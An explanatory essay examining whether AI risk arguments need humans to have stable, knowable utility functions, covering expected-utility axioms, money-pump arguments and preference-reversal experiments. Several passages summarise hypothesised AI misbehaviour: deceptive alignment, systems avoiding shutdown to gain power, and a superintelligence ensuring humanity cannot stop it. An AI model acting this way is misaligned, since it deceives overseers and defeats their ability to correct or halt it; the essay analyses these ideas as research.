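# Do AI risk arguments require humans to have stable, knowable utility functions?

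## What a utility function is and where AI risk arguments use one

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes someone prefers. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, and philosophers use them to explain what it means to choose rationally. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use them to explain why AI might be dangerous. The simplest version of the worry is that a very capable AI system would maximise a utility function of its own that differs from what humans want, and that humans would lose the resulting conflict.

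A common reply is that humans have no utility function for the AI's to differ from. People contradict themselves and change their minds, and they often work out what they want only when somebody asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that much AI research implicitly assumes preferences are stable, stored inside the person and merely revealed by choice. They think decades of psychology and economics contradict this. The main scholarly version of the criticism is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), which criticises what it calls the "preferentist" approach. Roughly, a preferentist thinks that a utility function models human choice well, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI system is one that satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. *Toward a Theory of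 Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static.

These papers are mostly about how researchers try to make AI systems behave well. To use the complaint against the claim that AI is dangerous, a critic has to find the premise that needs a human utility function, then say whether it needs the function to exist, to stay the same over time, or to be knowable by someone else.

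### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparative attitude, either wanting one option more than another or being indifferent between them. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, defines both using one relation, written A ≾ B, which means that the person finds B at least as preferable as A. If A ≾ B holds and B ≾ A does not, the person strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, the person's preferences are incomplete, because they do not rank A and B even as equal.

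A bare ranking doesn't pin down much. If someone likes apples best, then bananas, then citrus fruit, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the ranking and so do 100, 2, 1. To give the gaps between the numbers a meaning, decision theorists bring in gambles. They use the word "lottery" for any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, or probabilities the person is happy to treat as known. A bet on one number in European roulette is a lottery, with a 1 in 37 chance of winning, and so is an operation that has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients. If a lottery L gives outcome O<sub>k</sub> with probability p<sub>k</sub>, its expected utility is

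EU(L) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> · u(O<sub>k</sub>)

In words, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit this formula. There are four conditions, or axioms, which apply to any lotteries L, M and N (the wording here stays close to Stefánsson's):

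- Completeness: L ≾ M, or M ≾ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≾ M and M ≾ N, then L ≾ N.
- Continuity: if L ≺ M ≺ N, then for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the person is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: take a gamble that gives L with some probability p above zero and N otherwise, and a second gamble that is the same except that M replaces L. The person finds the second at least as preferable as the first exactly when L ≾ M.

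Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Stefánsson finds this compelling when the options are all pension plans, but less so when they include curing cancer and eradicating poverty. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, partly because the theorem covers hypothetical lotteries that nobody will ever face.

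Few people reject transitivity. The ordering of numbers is transitive, so numbers can't represent preferences that aren't. People who violate the axiom may also be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to them but together leave them worse off by their own preferences.

Many people insist that no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for £10, which seems to violate continuity, but they would presumably risk crossing a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped. Independence requires ignoring whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them, which sounds reasonable, though many people don't do it.

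Now the theorem. If someone's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms, then there is a function u such that

L ≾ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M)

and, conversely, anyone whose preferences fit such a function satisfies the axioms. The function is almost unique. Any other function that does the job has the form a + b·u, where a is any number and b is any positive number. Temperature works in a similar way: Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and different units, but they agree on whether the gap between two temperatures is twice the gap between two others. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, accordingly does not count the zero point as a real fact about the person.

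The theorem does not give humanity as a whole a utility function. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so adding Ana's numbers to Ben's is meaningless until somebody decides how to align the two scales, and the axioms don't determine how to do that.

### What one measurement can and cannot establish

Suppose Ana prefers apples (A) to bananas (B), and bananas to citrus fruit (C). Since the zero and the unit are free, set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), offer Ana a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble between an apple and a citrus fruit, then vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. Say this happens when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the citrus. Then

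u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and bananas sit seven tenths of the way up from citrus to apples. Someone who had started with u(A) = 70 and u(C) = 20 would have arrived at u(B) = 55, which is also seven tenths of the way up.

This doesn't yet show that Ana has a utility function, because a single question of this kind always yields some number. She has one only if the numbers keep fitting her preferences as she answers more questions. Suppose the same method gives dates (D) a utility of 0.4. A coin toss between an apple and some dates then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as a banana, so Ana should be indifferent between the coin toss and the banana. If she isn't, no utility function fits her preferences, because her earlier answers already fixed the numbers.

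Stefánsson stresses that a person who satisfies the axioms can be *represented as* maximising expected utility, which doesn't imply that the utility corresponds to anything the person recognises. Philosophers disagree about whether utility is more than this representation. Buchak separates psychological realists, who take utility to be something real in the mind, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who take it to be only a convenient description of preferences. The objection that nobody has ever found a utility function inside a brain therefore counts against some realists but not against formalists. Formalists would have a problem if Ana refused to treat the coin toss and the banana as equals.

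The theorem covers preferences at a single time, so it gives no reason to expect a person's utility function to be stable over time. If Ana were asked again in March, she might be indifferent at a 50% chance of the apple, which would put bananas at 0.5. Her preferences could satisfy all four axioms on both days, even though her utility function from January would no longer describe them.

Moral judgements raise the same difficulty with more at stake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who made moral decisions over repeated sessions and came to rely on fewer features of each case. They may have learned what mattered to them, in which case a designer should prefer their later answers. Or the earlier answers may be the better guide, because participants gave them while still weighing all the information. We can't tell from their choices which answers an AI system should follow.

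As Buchak explains, the theorem allows someone to work out a person's entire utility function from their preferences between pairs of options, even if that person doesn't know what it is. Ana only has to compare gambles; she need not know that bananas are worth 0.7 to her. But the procedure requires her preferences over a very large set of lotteries, most of them imaginary. An observer has only a limited record of what Ana has said and done, sometimes in a hurry or by mistake, and the theorem doesn't show how to infer her preferences from that record. It guarantees only that a utility function exists, and only for someone who satisfies the axioms.

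### Whose function, and for what

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because people do not specify whose utility function they mean. In arguments about AI risk, the term can refer to the AI's objective, the human objective its designers want it to serve, or the measure someone uses to judge whether an outcome is harmful.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and its designers use tonnes produced per day as its reward function, the numerical score they train or design the system to maximise. Tonnes per day is then the objective, or at least the designers' attempt at one, since a trained system may end up pursuing something else. It is only a proxy objective for the human target, which is whatever the owners and neighbours want from the plant, all things considered. If the system raises output by poisoning the river, people will call the result bad, and they need some measure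 of harm to do so. Only the reward function has to be a number here, because the software needs something to compute. The neighbours can prefer a clean river to a poisoned one even if their preferences about nearly everything else are incomplete and keep changing.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* discusses utility maximisation in terms of the AI's objective. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) It defines utility maximisation as always doing what maximises a particular utility function, given a particular set of beliefs about the world. Such an agent is worrying because, if it wants things to go a certain way, it has reason to control anything that gives it leverage over how they go. This reasoning doesn't depend on human preferences. The article also cautions that "goal-directedness" is a vague word, and that the kind favoured by economic pressure or training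 may not be the kind that leads to a drive for control. This is a serious doubt about the risk argument, but it concerns AI systems, so evidence that people are inconsistent would not settle it.

Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, also describes the human target mathematically. He says that on the common picture, there is a set of human preferences X and a machine with a goal function Y, and the hard part is finding a map from X to Y that preserves the structure. He objects that people disagree about values more than they tend to realise, so there is no single X. He also argues that even one person's preferences cannot be put into a machine so that it acts as that person would have preferred. Both objections concern X and the map. If Vinding is right, a machine can still have a Y, but it will be hard to find one that suits everyone.

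*ai agents have contextual utility functions* lays out an argument it attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In this argument, an artificial superintelligence could outsmart humanity on its own and would maximise a utility function. Given current training technology, that function would not be completely aligned with human values. Humans, or the environment they prefer, would eventually get in the way, so the superintelligence would plan to become independent and to make sure humanity could not stop it. The argument refers to only one utility function, the AI's, and compares it with "human values".

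The critics' case is strongest against that matching step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers typically describe two well-known worries, deceptive alignment and goal misgeneralisation, as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one humans intended. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but goes wrong in new conditions. Describing these worries as a mismatch requires both functions to exist. But researchers may not have to describe them that way, since the owners of the chemical plant could tell that something had gone wrong without having a utility function.

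The usual definitions of alignment don't settle the point either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as the technical work of getting an AI system to act reliably in accordance with the values of some person or group. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe it as aligning AI systems with "an appropriate set of values". Neither description mentions a utility function, and the alignment target (whatever the AI is supposed to conform to) could just as well be a set of instructions or norms. Dale and Saad add that a growing number of AI researchers think the problem is hard, and that continuing on the present course without solving it would bring near-term catastrophic risks, including human extinction. Extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

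### Four hypotheses

People who argue for or against utility functions in AI safety often have different hypotheses in mind, of which there are at least four.

| Hypothesis | What it asserts | Role of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | The first artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, will behave as if it maximises some utility function | The AI's objective |
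| ASI | As AI moves well beyond human ability, it will behave more and more as if it maximises one | The AI's objective |
| Human | Utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences for safety research | The human target, and sometimes the measure of harm |
| CEV | With enough time and resources for reflection, a given person's values would converge on some utility function | The human target, or the measure of harm |

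Almost any system behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, for instance one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. The AGI and ASI hypotheses are therefore informative only if the function is about something more ordinary, such as how much of some product exists or who controls a territory.

The human hypothesis is the vaguest of the four, because a model can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. It can be true even if people often break the axioms, provided they don't break them too badly in the cases researchers care about. The CEV hypothesis is named after coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, where their wishes agree. Someone can accept this hypothesis while denying that any utility function fits anybody today, because it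 concerns only where reflection would end. It also leaves open how anyone else would discover that endpoint. In Yudkowsky's original vision, different people would also converge on about the same values.

One can consistently accept the ASI hypothesis and reject both hypotheses about people. Human inconsistency is some indirect evidence against the AGI hypothesis, since humans are the one familiar example of general intelligence and are at best rough maximisers. Defenders of the ASI hypothesis can answer that the pressures towards consistency grow with ability, so a system far beyond human level would be closer to an ideal maximiser than people are.

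Two arguments for catastrophic risk use these ideas. The first is that AI will seek power, because capable systems with many different final goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off (a claim known as instrumental convergence), and so might take control away from humans. The second is that AI will pursue the wrong goals, because designers cannot reliably specify or train in what people care about, so a capable system may pursue something else and do people great harm.

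## Whether rational agents must have a utility function

People who expect advanced AI to maximise a utility function often defend this with the coherence argument, a general claim about rationality. They argue that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return. If the argument works for every agent, it should work for humans too, so it seems to be a reason to think that people have utility functions, or at least ought to.

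The descriptive claim is that a utility function fits the preferences people actually have, while the normative claim is that people would do better if their preferences were consistent enough for one to fit. Someone can hold the normative claim and reject the descriptive one, just as a doctor can recommend exercise because she thinks the patient isn't getting enough.

### What rationalist writers said about people

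Critics usually have in mind the rationalists, a loose community of writers on reasoning and AI that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Some of them did talk as though people had utility functions. Sotala (2010), an early objector from within the community, complained in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* that much of the site's discussion assumed individual humans have them. He accepted that an enormously complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but thought it misleading to talk this way. He wrote that utility functions suit the design of AI systems because designers want predictable behaviour and stable preferences, which people lack.

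Sotala suggested looking at models such as decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, someone choosing between two options keeps shifting attention from one possible payoff to another. Each shift adds some weight to one option, and the person chooses when an option's total crosses a threshold. Important decisions have a higher threshold, so they take longer. But even this model assumes that a person would value a given outcome the same amount every time they reached it. Sotala thought this was plainly false, which is an objection more to the stability of utility functions than to their existence.

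One reader replied that economists who assume people are roughly rational can predict a lot, for instance that people buy less of something when its price goes up. Sotala conceded that the model was sometimes useful. Another reader wondered why, if people have no utility functions, nobody on the site had got rich by offering people bets they were sure to lose. He then answered that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

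*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) came closer to a considered descriptive claim. Muehlhauser and Helm worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They wrote that people violate the axioms of utility theory and "don't seem to know their own desires and values". They also called human values dynamic, complex and difficult to specify, which does not suggest a stable utility function that others can easily identify.

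Muehlhauser and Helm suggested, as a possibility for researchers to investigate, that each person may have something like a "hidden" utility function. Neuroscientists distinguish a habit-like system in the brain, which repeats whatever earned a reward before, from a "model-based" system, which works out what an action would lead to. The hidden utility function would be in the model-based system, and behaviour would fail to express it consistently because habit also affects choice. Muehlhauser and Helm also thought that human inconsistency could make AI more dangerous. A machine told to satisfy human desires couldn't build a world to suit contradictory ones, so it might instead rewire people to want something simple, such as lying on the ground, because that would be easier.

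The best-known statement of the coherence argument is mostly normative. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, calls the finding that humans don't maximise expected utility "a very tame idea nowadays". He recommends expected utility to people for checking their own decisions, and treats it as the default guess about how a very advanced AI would look from outside. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also begins her reconstruction of the argument with the normative claim that whatever you care about, you are best off assigning consistent values. The critics have a fair complaint about how some rationalists talked, but the argument doesn't assume that people already have utility functions.

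### The hospital budget

Yudkowsky's main example is a hospital administrator called Robert, whom he takes from a psychology experiment of 2000. Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs, and most participants were angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and supposes that he cares only about how many lives he saves. His options include:

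- the transplant, which costs $1 million and saves one life
- a dialysis machine, which costs $100,000 and saves three
- hygiene training for nurses, which costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100.

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine. He has then spent $1 million on one life while refusing to spend about $33,000 on each of three others. If he bought the machine instead, he would save two more people and have $900,000 left. More generally, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget, Robert could save more people with the same money whenever his choices don't fit any single price per life. So if he is already saving as many people as he can, he must be choosing as if he put the same price on each life.

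Robert need not have a price in mind, though. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, refuses every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then, as Yudkowsky points out, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

Robert might also think a child's life counts for more than an old person's, in which case he isn't trying to maximise a simple count of lives. He can still be wasteful, as Yudkowsky shows with an example about fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades.

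But avoiding waste doesn't require a settled exchange rate. Suppose Robert has two plans, one better for children and the other for the elderly, and neither is wasteful. He can't say which is better, so he tosses a coin. An observer could probably find a rate that fits the plan he ends up with, but Robert doesn't prefer that plan to the other. He needn't be indifferent either. His preferences may be incomplete, so that even finding the money to save one more patient under one of the plans wouldn't settle the matter for him.

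### Losing a cent on pizza

Cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit. Suppose Ana prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, each by enough to be worth a cent. If she has a mushroom slice, a dealer can charge her a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to swap that for onion, and a third to swap back to mushroom. She then has the same kind of slice she started with and three cents less. Yudkowsky uses the same toppings and fee.

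| Offer | Why Ana accepts | What she then has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple for her mushroom slice, plus one cent | She prefers pineapple to mushroom | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Onion for her pineapple slice, free | She prefers onion to pineapple | Onion | 1 cent |
| Mushroom for her onion slice, free | She prefers mushroom to onion | Mushroom | 1 cent |

Ana now has what she started with, minus one cent, and the dealer can repeat the trades. No utility function fits her preferences, because they aren't transitive.

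She could escape by looking ahead, if she knew what was coming. Once she had the onion slice she would swap it for mushroom, so giving up pineapple for onion really means ending up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple, so she should stop after the first trade, having paid a cent for a slice she likes better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that foresight defeats this kind of pump, and he constructs one that it doesn't defeat. Put in terms of pizza, the dealer makes up to three offers, and Ana knows about all of them from the start:

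1. She can pay one cent to keep her mushroom slice and end the dealing.
2. If she refuses, she can swap mushroom for onion and end the dealing.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap mushroom for pineapple or keep what she has.

Ana reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take pineapple. The second offer is therefore really a choice between onion and pineapple, and she would take onion. That makes the first offer a choice between onion and a mushroom slice that costs her a cent. She prefers the mushroom slice even at that price, so her foresight leads her to pay for a slice she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

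Yudkowsky describes a similar trap for people who violate the independence axiom. Suppose Ana prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Someone is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads she gets nothing, and if it lands tails she gets whichever prize a switch is set to, the certain million or the 90% chance of five. The switch is set to the million. Before the toss she is comparing a 50% chance with a 45% chance, so she pays a cent to move the switch. The coin lands tails. Now she is comparing a certainty with a 90% chance, so she pays another cent to move it back. (Foresight would help here too. If she knew she was going to move it back, she could save both cents.)

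According to Gustafsson, there are compelling money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to one for continuity. He thinks preferences are irrational if they would force someone into a pointless loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone actually meeting a dealer who exploits them. This standard is stricter than most people would want for practical advice.

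### Incomplete preferences

Cyclic preferences are strange, and most people who noticed they had them would probably want to fix them. Incomplete preferences are much more ordinary. Suppose Ana is comparing a job in Lisbon (A), the same job with an extra €500 a year (A+), and a job in Oslo (B). She prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B. She isn't indifferent between A and B, because if she were, she would prefer A+ to B.

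She has an offer of A+. Someone lets her swap it for B, and since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she agrees. Then someone lets her swap B for A, and since she doesn't prefer B to A, she agrees again. She now has the Lisbon job without the €500, which she considers worse than the offer she started with.

Ana's preferences allowed both swaps but required neither, whereas the pizza dealer's customer wanted every trade she made. So Ana can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A+, she refuses A and keeps B. She loses nothing, because B isn't worse than A+, and she doesn't act against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

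The rule never forces her to act against her preferences in longer sequences either, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can see which offers are coming. Suppose the rule stopped her from taking X, because X was worse than an option T she had turned down earlier, and left her with Y even though she preferred X to Y. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than T. Every option still open to her would then be worse than something she had turned down, and she would have avoided that position by looking ahead.

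Many writers on AI cite "coherence theorems", by which they mean proofs that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something needlessly bad. The theorems they cite prove less than that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom and doesn't show that violating its axioms leads to losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but this constrains only beliefs, not preferences. Yudkowsky says the real argument is the complete class theorem, a result by the statistician Abraham Wald. That theorem does concern needlessly bad policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are already complete and transitive.

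The philosopher Elliott Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems in the advertised sense. According to Bales (2023) in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Thornley also argues that no money-pump argument for completeness can succeed in the case of AI.

Defenders reply that this dispute is partly about what counts as a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky uses a looser formula, roughly that if you aren't "shooting yourself in the foot" in some particular way, observers can view you as coherent in some corresponding way. Mathematicians can prove results of that kind. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one state of the world to another, and nobody can make money by taking it on a round trip. If it would pay to move from state A to B and from B to C, it won't also pay to move from C back to A. This is a theorem about coherence, but it assumes complete preferences, since the agent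 has a price for every possible move. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his essay contains no real theorems, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

So the two sides agree on most of the mathematics. They disagree about whether a sensible agent would have complete preferences.

### Whether completeness is reasonable

One argument for completeness is that agents without it miss opportunities. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a different one only if both prefer it. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't rank anchovy against either.

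If John and David have mushroom, John will veto a switch to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David will veto a switch to pepperoni. They would do better to make a deal before any switch is offered. John agrees to let anchovy replace mushroom with some probability, and David agrees to let pepperoni replace anchovy with some other probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to commit itself to more complete ones. Wentworth now withdraws his 2019 claim that such an agent need not be doing anything wrong.

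But missing a gain is different from falling into a money pump. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that we can expect many real systems to avoid money pumps, but far fewer to take every certain gain. The example also depends on the friends planning ahead when they make the deal but judging each swap separately once trading begins, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is an odd combination. If the friends planned the whole sequence, they could accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom.

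Gustafsson's more direct argument is a money pump that seems to force an agent with incomplete preferences to pay. Ana holds A+ again. Let A− be the Lisbon job with €500 less than A, and B− the Oslo job with €500 less than B. She can't rank any of the Lisbon jobs against either of the Oslo ones. She knows in advance that she will be offered A, then A−, then B, then B−. Accepting one ends the sequence, and if she refuses them all she keeps A+.

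Ana is cautious in that she won't risk getting something worse than she could have had unless she might also get something better. At the last offer she might choose either B− or A+, so refusing B would risk getting B−, with no chance of anything she prefers to B. She would therefore take B at the third offer. At the second she might choose either A− or B, so refusing A would risk getting A−, with no chance of anything she prefers to A. She therefore takes A at the first offer and gives up €500 a year that she could have kept.

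Ana's rule would protect her here too. If she refused B she would never accept B−, and if she refused A she would never accept A−, so she would end up with either B or A+. Gustafsson's argument works only if she ignores what she has already turned down. He thinks she should, because he holds that a choice should depend only on the options that remain. In comments replying to Thornley, he says that an agent at the second swap has no reason to rule out the worse option, because the better one is no longer available. He considers the rule a kind of "resolute choice", which means sticking to a plan even if you now prefer something else. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, since completing one's preferences would avoid them as well.

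That last point is fair, but if the rule and complete preferences both prevent the loss, then the threat of loss doesn't favour complete preferences. Gustafsson may still be right that ideally rational agents ignore the past. For predicting what a machine will do, though, it matters more whether somebody could build one that follows the rule, and the rule doesn't look hard to implement.

Gustafsson also answers the complaint that nobody could rank every pair of options. He points out that a calculator can work out any sum when asked without storing them all. Likewise, a person with complete preferences needs only a procedure for ranking options as they come up. This makes completeness a less absurd demand on a finite mind, but it doesn't help someone who has thought hard about Lisbon and Oslo and still can't rank them.

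### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

Even if a good money-pump argument supported every axiom, a prediction about AI would need the further premise that advanced systems will avoid being exploited. Bales rejects both the claim that every axiom has such an argument and the further premise. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how AI behaves, but he thinks the case for the axioms fails at continuity. An agent who violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

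Bales also doubts that competition removes exploitable preferences. Company boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even if each member's are transitive. Firms with such boards survive in highly competitive markets. He infers that the danger of exploitation is small in practice, or that voting has advantages that outweigh it.

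To exploit a system in this way, somebody has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved. Someone who can do all that might find fraud or threats easier, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Consistency also has drawbacks. Checking every choice against a detailed model of the world takes too much computation, and engineers who spend their time removing inconsistencies could have made the system better at something else. Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete protection probably outweigh the benefits. He accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations that arise often and carry a real risk of exploitation.

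All this applies at least as strongly to people, who have less computing power and no engineers working on them. The LessWrong reader noticed that people avoid sure losses by distrusting clever bets, which is easier than making their preferences consistent.

### A change of taste between Monday and Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday Ana has a voucher for a mushroom pizza but prefers pineapple, so she pays a cent to exchange it. On Tuesday she prefers mushroom, so she pays another cent to change it back. She now has her original voucher and two cents less. By either day's preferences, she would have been better off keeping the voucher and her money.

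Yet her preferences are consistent on each day, just as her preferences among fruit could be consistent in both January and March. Her loss comes from the change in her preferences, and money-pump arguments apply only to agents whose preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson says that his agents don't revise their preferences along the way.

Elections can have the same effect on a country. Bales imagines one government that prefers X to Y, a second that prefers Y to Z, and a third that prefers Z to X. Each government may be consistent, but someone who dealt with all three could lead the country through a series of trades back to where it started.

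Defenders of the coherence argument can't plausibly say that the loss makes a change of taste irrational, because they would have to say the same about learning to like olives or giving up a career that has stopped being rewarding. If Ana saw the change coming, she might be wise to wait until Tuesday before exchanging anything, but she could do that without fixing her tastes for life. So the possibility of losing money doesn't show that a rational person's utility function must stay the same, even if it shows that she must have one at any given moment.

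### What follows for people

Even if the coherence argument is sound and every fully rational agent has a utility function at each moment, people may not have one. The argument shows that inconsistent preferences could leave people worse off by their own standards. It can't show that people's preferences are consistent, because it allows that they may not be. Experiments in which people violate the axioms therefore refute the descriptive claim that people's preferences are consistent, but not the normative claim that they should be.

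The argument also doesn't single out a utility function for an inconsistent person to adopt. Ana could replace her pizza cycle with any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings, and each would protect her from the dealer equally well. Yudkowsky himself says that coherence doesn't determine which things to value or how much.

An AI system meant to serve Ana would have to get that choice right, because a poor one could hurt her. Bales notes this problem in the case of an AI with cyclic preferences that builds a consistent successor: the successor will sometimes pay for things the original thinks are worse. An AI that made people's preferences consistent for them could cause the same problem. Suppose it decided that Ana's ranking was onion, then pineapple, then mushroom. That ranking is consistent, so no dealer could take money from the AI through a cycle of trades. But the AI would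 spend Ana's money on exchanging her mushroom slice for an onion one, even though she prefers mushroom to onion.

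## What experiments show about human preferences

Ana's pizza cycle is invented, and economists have usually assumed that real people's tastes are more consistent than hers and don't change. They didn't base this assumption on measurements. Stigler and Becker (1977) gave its best-known defence in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They admitted that they couldn't prove this directly but argued that it was a useful assumption, because economists who can explain a change in behaviour as a change in taste will stop there instead of looking for a change in prices or incomes.

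Their main example is music. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change in taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that the person has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is music *appreciation* and Z is everything else. The person produces appreciation from listening time t and skill S:

M = M(t, S)

Listening to music builds skill, so an hour at the opera yields more appreciation at forty than at twenty. The same appreciation now takes less time, so the person consumes more of it, even though the utility function U hasn't changed. By contrast, past heroin use makes euphoria harder to produce, so a user can take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

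This kind of stability is very hard to refute, because an economist can attribute any change in someone's behaviour to skill or some other hidden quantity. Stigler and Becker's theory makes the utility function more stable but also harder to know, since an observer can count hours of listening but not units of appreciation.

Experimenters test whether people's preferences are consistent by asking them the same question in different forms or at different times and comparing the answers.

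### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people attend to different things when they choose between bets and when they put a price on them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
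- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the first bet pays $3.95 and the second pays $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

Suppose someone picks the safer bet, then asks $4 for it and $6 for the riskier one. A lowest selling price is supposed to be the sum that is exactly as good as the bet, so

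EU(safer) > EU(riskier) = u($6) > u($4) = EU(safer)

which is impossible. No utility function fits those answers. Yet 127 of the 173 students answered this way without exception: in every pair where they had picked the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the riskier one.

Carelessness alone would have produced mistakes in both directions, but 144 students never made the opposite reversal. Students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they reversed as when they didn't, so the reversals were not confined to near ties.

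In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones and encouraged them to reconsider. They still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who had three times chosen a nearly certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600. He had priced the first bet at 400 points each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

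Economists doubted the psychologists' findings of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed possible flaws in the earlier experiments, such as weak incentives, confusion, and students expecting psychologists to deceive them. The reversals persisted under all the controls, and in their data were more common when students played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had experience with betting.

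Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, so they overprice bets with big prizes. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

Another possibility is that people's choices go in circles. Someone might prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. They would then be reporting intransitive preferences accurately. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this by repeatedly offering people a choice between a bet and various sums of money, then inferring the bet's value from how often each person took it. With these inferred values, the reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained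 were small. When the same people named prices directly, they showed the usual strong reversals.

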